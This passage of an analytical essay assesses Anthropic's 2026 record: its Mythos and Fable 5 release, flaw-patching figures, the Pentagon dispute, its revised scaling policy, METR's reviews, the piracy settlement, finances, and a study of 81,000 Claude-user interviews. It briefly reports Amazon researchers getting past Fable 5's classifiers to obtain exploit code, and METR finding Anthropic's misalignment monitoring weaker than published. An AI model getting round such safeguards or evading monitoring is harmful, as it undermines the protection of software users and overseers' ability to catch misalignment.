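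| November 2 | Anthropic has reported 5,087 flaws, and maintainers have patched 629 |

The release came far too early by the condition Amodei gave on stage. At the last count before the launch, on May 22, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Coopersmith (2026) passed this count on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

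The release was defensible under the condition in the April announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) justified it by the new safeguards. The two models are the same underneath, but in Fable 5 small automated systems called classifiers check each exchange, and an older model answers any request that looks dangerous. If the classifiers work, attackers can't use Fable 5 to look for flaws, so it matters less how many flaws remain unpatched. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, a period that began around the time of the talk. Amodei told the students that the company needed time to make the models safer to use, which may have referred to this work, but the only condition she put on the release was patching.

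Researchers at Amazon found a gap in the safeguards almost at once. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. It then tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that every one could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that the bypass had therefore given attackers nothing new, but it still trained another classifier.

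*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company said that government testers had called its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review of the security concerns.

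### What the head start achieved

Nine weeks of restricted access were meant to let defenders repair software before attackers got equally powerful tools. The harshest outside assessment comes from Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Poireault (2026) described his work in November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Garrity excluded 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn from the ledger's 7,349 entries. Of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and not yet sent 193. Since early September the ledger had grown by 4,613 entries, while the number of fixes had risen by only 15.

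Anthropic's own summary lists 629 patched flaws, almost three times the 217 in the ledger. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, the 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", while the 629 also include flaws for which maintainers released a fix but whose entries weren't marked that way. Even by the larger count, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

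The ledger also omits the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, because it covers only open-source software. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 early partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by the start of June. In its May progress report, Anthropic said that one partner, Palo Alto Networks, had just issued more than five times its usual number of patches. Most of the benefit may come from such work, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

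Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By November the number of candidates had risen to 37,966. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they reviewed. That rate does not cover the other five-sixths of the candidates. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

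The maintainers then have to check the findings. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that some asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

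Garrity also concluded that the danger was overstated, which the data do not support. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the standard public catalogue and found that attackers had exploited only two. But attackers will seldom get to use a flaw that defenders find and fix first, so a successful programme would produce the same low number. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, as KIberblick noted.

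Amodei's condition was probably never practical. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched 532 more of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, about three a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to deal with the other 4,458, even if Claude found nothing new. Some of those reports are false alarms and others don't matter much, so the patching that "needs to be done" is a smaller job. Anthropic has never said how much smaller, so outsiders can't tell when the condition would have been met.

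### Did the delay suit Anthropic?

A less flattering explanation for the delay is that Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve Mythos Preview to everyone. If so, it gave up little by withholding the model. Amodei said on stage that compute was scarce, and the model was expensive. Anthropic set its price, once the free credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Two months later it offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 and $50. In the meantime, dozens of large organisations got to try Mythos Preview, and the press reported that Anthropic had built something too dangerous to sell. Garrity wondered whether the whole project was "an overhyped marketing campaign".

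The wait didn't visibly hurt sales either. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and those two quarters include the whole period when the public couldn't use a Mythos-class model.

Scarce compute does not explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for vetted defenders after releasing Fable 5 to the public. The two are the same model at the same price, so Anthropic could have served the less guarded Mythos 5 to the public too. It was still restricting Mythos 5.1 in the same way in September. It also accepted safeguards that would annoy paying programmers by blocking some of their ordinary work. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, and the classifier it added in June made false alarms more common.

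Anthropic may have done this to protect people from cyberattacks, or to avoid the lawsuits and new regulation that would follow an attack carried out with Claude. Both motives would lead to the same policy, so we can't tell from the record which one Anthropic had. The commercial explanation is plausible for part of the first nine weeks but weak for the restrictions that have lasted since.

### Advertising and customers' chats

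Keeping advertisements out of Claude cost Anthropic less. The company announced the policy in February in *Claude is a space to think* (2026), a few weeks after OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. It left open the possibility of changing the policy, saying it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit it. Amodei was still citing the policy with approval in May.

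Anthropic then built a marketing campaign on it, with Super Bowl commercials that showed chatbots interrupting personal conversations with sales pitches. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the commercials dishonest. He said that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, and that advertising lets OpenAI serve people who can't pay. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his objection is fair, particularly since Amodei herself said at Stanford that wealth affects who uses AI.

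Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, so it gives up less by refusing advertisements than OpenAI would, since OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing. The policy is a good example of a case where responsibility and profit favor the same choice, so it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if they conflicted.

The rules on customers' data show a similar pattern. Until 2025, Anthropic did not ordinarily train its models on conversations with individual users. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025), it asked people on its free and personal paid plans whether it could. The window that asked them had the permission already switched on. If they left it on, Anthropic could keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Business, government and education customers and developers using the API were exempt.

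Anthropic needed the data to compete, and people could refuse. Still, the default favoured the company, and many users click through such windows without reading them. The customers with the most bargaining power kept the stronger protection and have since gained more. Axios reported that Anthropic's September release came with new privacy safeguards for business users. This supports Amodei's claim that buyers reward care, but only partly, because the care goes mostly to the buyers who can demand it. Amodei wanted the public to hold companies to account here, but individuals can do little beyond finding the setting that lets them refuse.

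### The Pentagon dispute

Amodei's argument about business customers depends on them wanting a cautious supplier. The Pentagon, one of Anthropic's best-known customers, wanted fewer restrictions and punished the company for refusing.

Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, Dario Amodei refused the department's final terms. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts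 military contractors' use of its models.

Anthropic was still willing to do most military work, and it objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it considered current models too unreliable to control them. The contract was a small part of the company's revenue, but the designation threatened much more because contractors and their suppliers might drop Claude as a precaution. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

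Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store the day after the break, and many AI researchers, whom Anthropic is always trying to hire, sympathised with its position. The company's total revenue kept growing quickly. Nobody can say how much more it would have earned without the dispute, but Rao's estimate is probably at the high end, because he made it to win a lawsuit.

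In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), from The Next Web. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

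The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A company that wants to prevent misuse needs some of that ability, so the ruling turns a safety measure into a reason not to buy from the company. Of all Anthropic's decisions, this one is the strongest evidence that it will give up money for a principle, and the clearest exception to Amodei's view that safety is good for sales.

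### A weaker promise and two delays

In the same week as the break with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up its best-known safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had promised that the company would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep pace. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the new version no longer contained that promise. Instead, the company would consider a delay if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It would also publish goals for reducing the risks of its models, and regular reports on those risks.

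Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that a pause by Anthropic alone would help nobody while its competitors carried on. The argument has some force, since if a careful company stops, less careful ones will continue without it. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

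Anthropic has since done more than its revised promise required. Six weeks after the revision, it withheld Mythos Preview, although by its own account the policy did not oblige it to. On November 30, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next frontier model, by at least six weeks so that its engineers could develop better safeguards. The company will also move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

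OpenAI announced a similar step for its own next model a few hours later. If the companies had discussed this beforehand, the delay would fit Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic announced first, which counts slightly against that reading. The delay also costs Anthropic fairly little in the short run, since it can go on selling its existing models.

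The difference between a promise and a choice matters mainly to people outside the company, who can point to the text if the company breaks a promise. They can be grateful when it chooses caution, but that choice gives them nothing to hold it to the next time, so more now depends on the judgment of the people in charge and on whether anyone can check what they report.

### METR's reviews

METR has come closest to doing that. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions.

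Their conclusions have been mixed. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them was low. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20, agreed as a best guess. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

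This finding is uncomfortable for a company that sells itself on safety, because its models' abilities are growing quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. If the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will not last long at this pace.

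METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Few companies give critics this much access or let them publish such verdicts, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. The arrangement still depends on the company's consent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration, saying the material could help other developers speed up too. That may be true, but readers have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed.

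Anthropic has supported laws that would make some of this compulsory. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws. After the Fable 5 suspension, it called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. In November Dario Amodei proposed requiring risk assessments, licensing outside auditors, and letting the government block models whose safeguards are too weak for their abilities. David Sacks, while he was President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Such rules would cost Anthropic less than they would cost a rival that doesn't yet have outside auditors. But they would also remove Anthropic's main excuse for not slowing down on its own, so self-interest explains only part of its support.

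### The pirated books

Anthropic's worst documented conduct was downloading more than seven million pirated copies of books from the internet in 2021 and 2022. Authors sued, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He found that Anthropic could have bought the books but pirated them to avoid what Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later used a lawful method, buying millions of printed books and scanning them.

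In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 works. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) dates the court's final approval to July 2026. US law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so damages at trial for the same works could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

The settlement was larger than Anthropic's revenue of about $1.4 billion for the quarter in which it was agreed. A year later, the company was earning that much in about eight days. Piracy did not stop the company from doing well, and may have helped by saving time when it was small. The downloads took place in its first two years, while the founders who wanted to put responsibility first were in charge.

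### Revenue, losses and the compute bet

If the claim is that good conduct goes with financial success, Anthropic's accounts so far only partly show that success. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, 12 times that of a year earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports from the company's filing that quarter-on-quarter growth had fallen to about 47%, and that an operating profit in the second quarter had turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for compute. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

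The operating loss was 3% of revenue, which is small for a company growing this fast. The future spending commitments of about $895 billion are more serious because they equal 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can pay for them only if it keeps growing, which is the bet Amodei described when the student asked about a bubble.

An example with invented figures shows how the bet works. Suppose an AI company has annual revenue of $50 billion and expects $100 billion in two years. Each dollar of revenue requires 60 cents of compute, and its other costs are fixed at $20 billion. The company can order the $60 billion of compute it expects to need now, and must then pay for it even if it sits idle. Or it can order $30 billion now and rent any more it needs later at 50% above the normal price.

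| Revenue in two years | Profit after ordering $60 billion of compute | Profit after ordering $30 billion and renting the rest |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | +$20 billion | +$5 billion |
| $75 billion | −$5 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| $50 billion | −$30 billion | $0 |

With the large order, the company needs $80 billion in revenue to break even. If its sales grew by half, it would still lose $5 billion, and if they stopped growing, it would lose $30 billion in a year. The small order is much safer, but it gives up most of the profit if demand arrives, and it works only if someone has spare compute to rent out. If nobody does, the company has to turn customers away, and they may not come back.

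Anthropic's third quarter resembled the top right of this table. Demand had exceeded the compute the company had booked, so it bought more at short notice and at high prices. Its long-term commitments reduce that problem but increase its exposure to a fall in demand. Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February that a company that bought too much compute could go bankrupt if its growth forecast was off by only a year.

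The change in growth that Daniela Amodei warned of may already have happened at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly. Two flat months may mean little, especially if customers are moving to Anthropic. But both companies have bought compute on the assumption that the whole market will keep expanding, and neither can cover its bills for long just by taking business from the other.

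The student had also asked about valuations and the pace of technical progress. METR's findings suggest that progress has sped up at Anthropic, so that part of the bubble argument looks weak at present. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, about 14 times its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Whether that valuation is too high depends on the same growth forecasts as whether the compute is excessive.

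The bet also affects safety. Large fixed payments for compute make every delay more expensive, because they are due whether or not Anthropic has a new model to sell. If the tension between safety and revenue is now about time, as Amodei put it, these commitments will raise the cost of taking time for safety. Since November, the company has also had public shareholders watching its results each quarter.

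### One company as evidence

Daniela Amodei's claim that business and doing good need not conflict is modest, since a single example would prove it, and Anthropic comes close to being one. It has held back its most dangerous tools, refused a powerful customer, the Pentagon, and let in outside critics, while growing at a speed few companies have ever matched. But it has made only a brief operating profit, and it pirated books on a mass scale and abandoned a safety promise. Readers who give more weight to the Pentagon dispute than to the piracy will accept the example more readily.

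Even read generously, that record would not show that responsibility caused Anthropic's growth. Demand for AI has also driven growth at companies that chose differently. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and brought advertisements to ChatGPT, and its quarterly revenue still almost tripled in a year, to $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic grew faster, but it also had very popular coding tools. The two companies differ in too many ways to determine how much of the gap is due to conduct.

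Commercial success may also make it easier for a company to act responsibly, just as higher profits sometimes lead companies to donate more. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon while its sales were multiplying and investors were competing to give it money. It took the pirated books when it was new and had almost no revenue. Two decisions can't establish a pattern, but these are what one would expect if companies find it easier to act on principle when business is good. Anthropic has not yet had a year in which revenue fell short of its compute bill, which would be a harder test.

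## What 81,000 interviews with Claude users show

Amodei's remarks about how people feel about AI rest largely on *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study Anthropic published seven weeks before the talk. Claude interviewed 80,508 people for the study, in 159 countries and 70 languages. She cited it when discussing over-reliance, and it is the most likely source for her statement that people in developing countries are "much more optimistic".

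### Who took part

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct research interviews. According to Anthropic's privacy pages, the tool ran on free and personal paid accounts but not on the company's business products.

Amodei got one detail about the interviewees wrong at Stanford. In McDowell's transcript, she says that some were Claude users and "some of them were users of other AI tools", but Anthropic recruited all of them through their Claude accounts. Although many surely used other tools too, and the questions were about AI in general, the sample excluded people who didn't use Claude, so it was narrower than her description suggests.

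The interviewees had chosen to use Claude and then chosen to spend 10 to 15 minutes talking about AI. Elegant Hack's blog post *Before You Cite That Study* likens this kind of research to "polling people at a Tesla dealership" about electric cars. The comparison fits this study much better than the one the post was responding to, Anthropic's earlier test of the interviewer on 1,250 professionals. The post wrongly assumed that those professionals were all Claude users, but Anthropic (2025) had found them through crowdworker platforms, websites where people do small paid tasks.

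The same post more usefully points out that a sample of enthusiasts can still provide good evidence of a product's faults. Anthropic concedes that the interviewees had "already found enough value to keep using AI". Their optimism is therefore unsurprising, but their complaints deserve attention.

Amodei called the Claude interviews the largest qualitative study she knew of, and by number of participants she is probably right. The biggest earlier projects Anthropic found were an archive of genocide survivors' testimony and the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, with about 60,000 participants each. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* cautions that those projects differed greatly from Anthropic's in depth and in what was at stake.

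### Claude as interviewer and coder

Claude asked everyone what they had last used an AI chatbot for, what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It then asked whether AI might develop in ways that went against their hopes or values. After each answer, it asked follow-up questions based on what the person had said.

One participant, a visual-effects artist with ADHD, posted the whole conversation online as *Interview with Claude* (2025). The artist wanted an assistant that would plan things without being asked. When Claude asked about "the larger hope" behind this, the artist said it was to be more organised and forget less. Claude then suggested that the deeper goal was to "free up mental bandwidth" and asked whether that sounded right, and the artist replied, "Yeah."

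Interviewers usually try to avoid leading questions of this kind, and one of the study's most appealing findings depends on the same follow-up. Many people began by talking about productivity, then spoke of time with their families when Claude asked what it would make possible for them. No doubt many of them meant it, but people asked for a larger hope are unlikely to give a modest answer, such as getting through their email faster.

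Some evidence suggests that an AI can do the basic job of interviewing. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or a small AI model, which was not Claude. The students all knew which they had. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text per interview. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. They also had to discard the AI's first four interviews because it malfunctioned. The interviews were about times the students had needed academic help, so the experiment didn't test whether people hold back when an AI company's own product asks them about AI.

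They may do the opposite. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study, reports that the researchers had not expected people to be so candid, and attributed this partly to the low social risk of confiding in a machine. A reader who had run large surveys inside other products replied that simple open questions had drawn equally personal answers there without AI.

Claude also analysed the interviews. Classifiers built on Claude sorted each person's main hope into one category and their fears into as many as applied. They also scored each person's overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted 5 or more as positive. A small team of researchers worked with the results, and Anthropic says its researchers "validate and interpret" the tool's findings.

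If Claude does both jobs, its errors may all run in the same direction. If it tends to read vague answers as hopeful, it will do so in thousands of interviews, and a larger sample will not cancel the error. Human coders are imperfect too. The two in the student experiment gave the same score for specificity only 53% of the time, though they were within one point of each other in 94% of cases. A one-point difference matters here because it separates a neutral 4 from a positive 5.

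Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (2026) notes that "qualitative" describes the purpose of research as well as the kind of data. By that definition, Anthropic's study is a hybrid, because it collected its material through conversation but reported much of it as percentages, as a survey would.

### What people feared

The most common concern was unreliability, such as invented facts and false citations, which 26.7% of interviewees raised. Jobs and the economy came next at 22.3%, followed by loss of human autonomy at 21.9% and cognitive atrophy, the loss of skill or habits of thought from relying on AI, at 16.3%. Only 6.7% raised existential risk, including uncontrollable AI and human extinction. Interviewees raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11% had none.

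These shares measure what people brought up in an open conversation. Someone who never mentioned extinction might still say yes if a pollster asked whether it worried them, so the figures aren't comparable with surveys that offer a list of dangers.

The leading complaint supports Amodei's view that customers want AI to make fewer things up. But some customers see safeguards as a fault in the product. Of those interviewed, 11.7% feared that AI would be too restricted, slightly more than the 10.8% who feared it would be too agreeable.

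The study gives less support to her explanation for public anxiety about AI. She told the students she believed much of it came from the feeling of not engaging one's brain. Among the Claude users interviewed, cognitive atrophy was only the fourth most common fear, and worry about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude toward AI.

Anthropic also looked for five pairs of benefits and harms anywhere in the interviews, and separated what people had seen for themselves from what they expected. Here 37% mention unreliability, which differs from the figure in the list of fears because the definitions are different.

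| Benefit | Seen | Expected | Matching harm | Seen | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 30% | 3% | Cognitive atrophy | 8% | 9% |
| Better decisions | 19% | 3% | Unreliability | 29% | 8% |
| Emotional support | 13% | 3% | Emotional dependence | 5% | 7% |
| Saving time | 37% | 13% | Illusory productivity | 17% | 1% |
| Economic gains | 19% | 9% | Economic displacement | 4% | 14% |

Anthropic concluded that people had mostly experienced the benefits they described, while the harms tended to be hypothetical. This holds for three of the pairs. The Next Web treated unreliability as the exception, but illusory productivity, in which people spend the time they save checking the AI's work or meeting higher expectations, is an even clearer one, because nearly everyone who raised it had experienced it.

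More than 3,000 people, or 4% of those interviewed, had seen economic displacement. One was a technical support specialist in the United States who lost a job in May because the employer wanted to use an AI system instead. Records of Claude use at work would miss such people, but interviews can reach them if they still have an account. The 4% also includes people who saw someone else displaced, so it isn't a rate of job loss.

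Observing others probably also explains the figures on cognitive atrophy in education. About 24% of teachers said they had seen it, presumably in their students, compared with 16% of students. Among tradespeople, 45% had seen benefits for learning and only 4% had seen atrophy. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people learn by choice, and becomes a shortcut when an institution sets the work. That is plausible, but tradespeople may also report less atrophy because they don't notice it in themselves and have no teacher to notice it for them. Experiments can avoid this problem by testing people's skills.

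### Why hope and fear went together

People who valued AI for something were often the ones who feared its matching harm. The link was strongest for emotional support. Of all interviewees, 16% mentioned emotional support as a benefit, 12% mentioned dependence as a harm, and 22% mentioned at least one of the two. About 6% must therefore have mentioned both, three times the roughly 2% expected if the two were unrelated.

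The most likely reason is that the same qualities produce both. An AI that is patient, never judges and is available at three in the morning comforts someone who is grieving, but also makes it easier not to call a friend. One South Korean interviewee said they had talked to Claude during a strained period with a friend when they should have talked to the friend, and that they lost the friendship.

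In another example, the visual-effects artist remembered on a flight that a job should have been running on a computer at home, and got Claude to find the file and start it. But AI video tools had taken so much of the artist's small paid work that the artist was planning to leave the trade. The artist said "I don't try to reconcile them" when Claude asked how the hopes and the harms fitted together.

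Economic hopes and fears were the least closely linked of the five pairs, with a correlation of 0.16 against an average of 0.25. The economic gains and risks tend to fall on different people. Among independent workers, 47% reported real economic benefits, compared with 14% of employees of institutions. Among freelance creative workers, 23% reported gains and 17% reported that their livelihoods had become precarious.

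Hybrid Horizons, citing the study's appendix, reports that the average correlation was 0.20 when people spoke from experience and 0.07 when they were speculating. It concludes that people discover the downsides of AI by using it. Some surely do, but a single interview with each person can't show which came first, and people who use AI more will have more good and bad experiences to report. Anthropic planned a further study of how Claude affects people's wellbeing over time, which is better suited to the question.

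The interview may have strengthened the link. Claude asked about hopes first and then about developments that would be "contrary to your vision", which encourages people to name the downside of whatever they have just wished for. Anthropic replies that the order of questions would have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce. This is good evidence that the interview did not create the whole pattern, but the order could still have raised all five figures. People who were keen on emotional support from AI worried more about getting it than about being denied it, although Anthropic points out that one might expect enthusiasts to defend their favourite use.

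Asking about hopes first probably made the interviews more positive, because the attitude score covered the whole conversation and only one of the main questions invited criticism. People may also have been tired by the time they reached that question. According to Hybrid Horizons, 97.6% gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns.

### Work and the fear of losing it

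In April 2026, Anthropic returned to the interviews to examine what people had said about jobs. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that a fifth of interviewees had voiced concern about economic displacement. It then compared interviewees' fears for their own jobs with "observed exposure", the percentage of an occupation's tasks for which people use Claude.

The share of people who said AI was replacing them, or soon would, rose by 1.3 points for every 10-point increase in exposure. So if people use Claude for 60% of the tasks in one job and 10% in another, the share who feel threatened should be about 6.5 points higher in the first. The most exposed quarter of interviewees mentioned the fear three times as often as the least exposed quarter, and people early in their careers mentioned it much more often than senior workers.

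Workers therefore worry most where Claude does the most work, which is some evidence that their fears aren't just a response to headlines. Employment data is needed to show whether those fears come true.

The analysis also complicates Amodei's distinction between AI that enables work and AI that replaces it. Among people whom AI had not slowed down, those who reported the largest speed gains worried most about their jobs, so a tool that helps someone work faster can also make them fear being replaced. People whom AI had slowed down were also more worried than average. Some were artists and writers who found AI useless for their own work but expected it to take their market.

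Interviewees mostly said they had become more productive, averaging 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The scale was lopsided, because 2 meant no change and 3 to 7 all meant improvement. Forty-two percent gave no clear indication either way.

About a quarter of interviewees indicated who gained from the extra productivity. Most of them named themselves, while 10% said that employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. Senior professionals named themselves more often than early-career workers (80% versus 60%). Anthropic warns that people using personal accounts may be more likely to see the gains as their own. Claude also had to infer many people's occupations and career stages from passing remarks, and could infer career stage in only about half of cases. Anthropic has since designed a regular survey of Claude users, the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, in which it can ask such questions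 directly.

### Are people in poorer countries much more optimistic?

Worldwide, 67% of interviewees viewed AI positively, and no country fell below 60%. Anthropic first wrote "people" instead of "interviewees" and corrected this the next day. The table gives the results for eight of Anthropic's twelve regions.

| Region | Interviewees (approximate) | Positive about AI | Not positive | Worried about jobs and the economy |
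|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 64.4% | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| North America | 23,000 | 65.5% | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 65.5% | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 19.3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 18.5% |
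| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 75.8% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

Anthropic misleadingly labels the people in the "not positive" column as negative. The worldwide positive and negative shares, 67% and 33%, add up to 100%, so the negative share must include everyone who scored a neutral 4. Some of the difference between regions may therefore be between mild approval and indifference.

The direction of Amodei's claim is right. She was also right to group parts of Asia with the United States and Europe, since East Asia's result is identical to North America's. But North America and South Asia are less than four percentage points apart, and the widest gap between any two regions, Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa, is only 11.4 points. If we picked one interviewee at random from each of those last two regions, there is a 57% chance that both would be positive or both would not. There is a 27% chance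 that only the African would be positive, and a 16% chance that only the European would be.

These figures support "somewhat more optimistic" but not "much more optimistic." Amodei's remark that the Global South is "almost universally" hopeful is even less accurate, since a quarter of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa and nearly a third in South Asia did not count as positive. Anthropic's own report used more cautious wording than its president did, describing the range between countries as narrow.

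Other findings support her claims more. About 18% of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in South Asia had no concerns about AI, roughly double the share in North America and Western Europe. The table's cut-off at 5 also doesn't show how strongly people feel, so Africans could be more enthusiastic than it suggests if many scored 7. Her description of AI as an equaliser matches what some people said. An entrepreneur in Cameroon, who had reached a professional level in several fields and could not afford many failures, used the same word. Starting a business was a more common hope in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, while people in North America more often wanted help managing their lives.

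Anthropic offers several explanations for the gap. People in emerging economies may see new technology as a way to get ahead, while people in richer ones may see it as a threat. Those in emerging economies were also less worried about jobs, perhaps because AI has not yet visibly entered their work or because they have more pressing economic problems.

Concern about jobs was 4.3 points less common in Sub-Saharan Africa than in Western Europe. Even if this concern turned everyone who had it from positive to not positive, the difference would explain only 4.3 points of the 11.4-point gap.

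Anthropic also suggests that its users in poorer countries may be early adopters who are unusually excited about technology. This is plausible because North America supplied roughly 60 interviewees per million inhabitants, and Sub-Saharan Africa fewer than two. A Claude user in Lagos is probably much less typical of Nigerians than one in Chicago is of Americans, so part of the gap may come from who uses Claude in each place. Only surveys that include people who don't use AI can separate this effect from a real difference in attitudes between countries.

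## Who fears AI: surveys of the general public

Anthropic's interviews with Claude users left out people who don't use AI, who worry about it more than people who do. A representative survey is meant to include them. The pollster either draws people at random from the whole population or recruits a broad mix, then weights their answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education.

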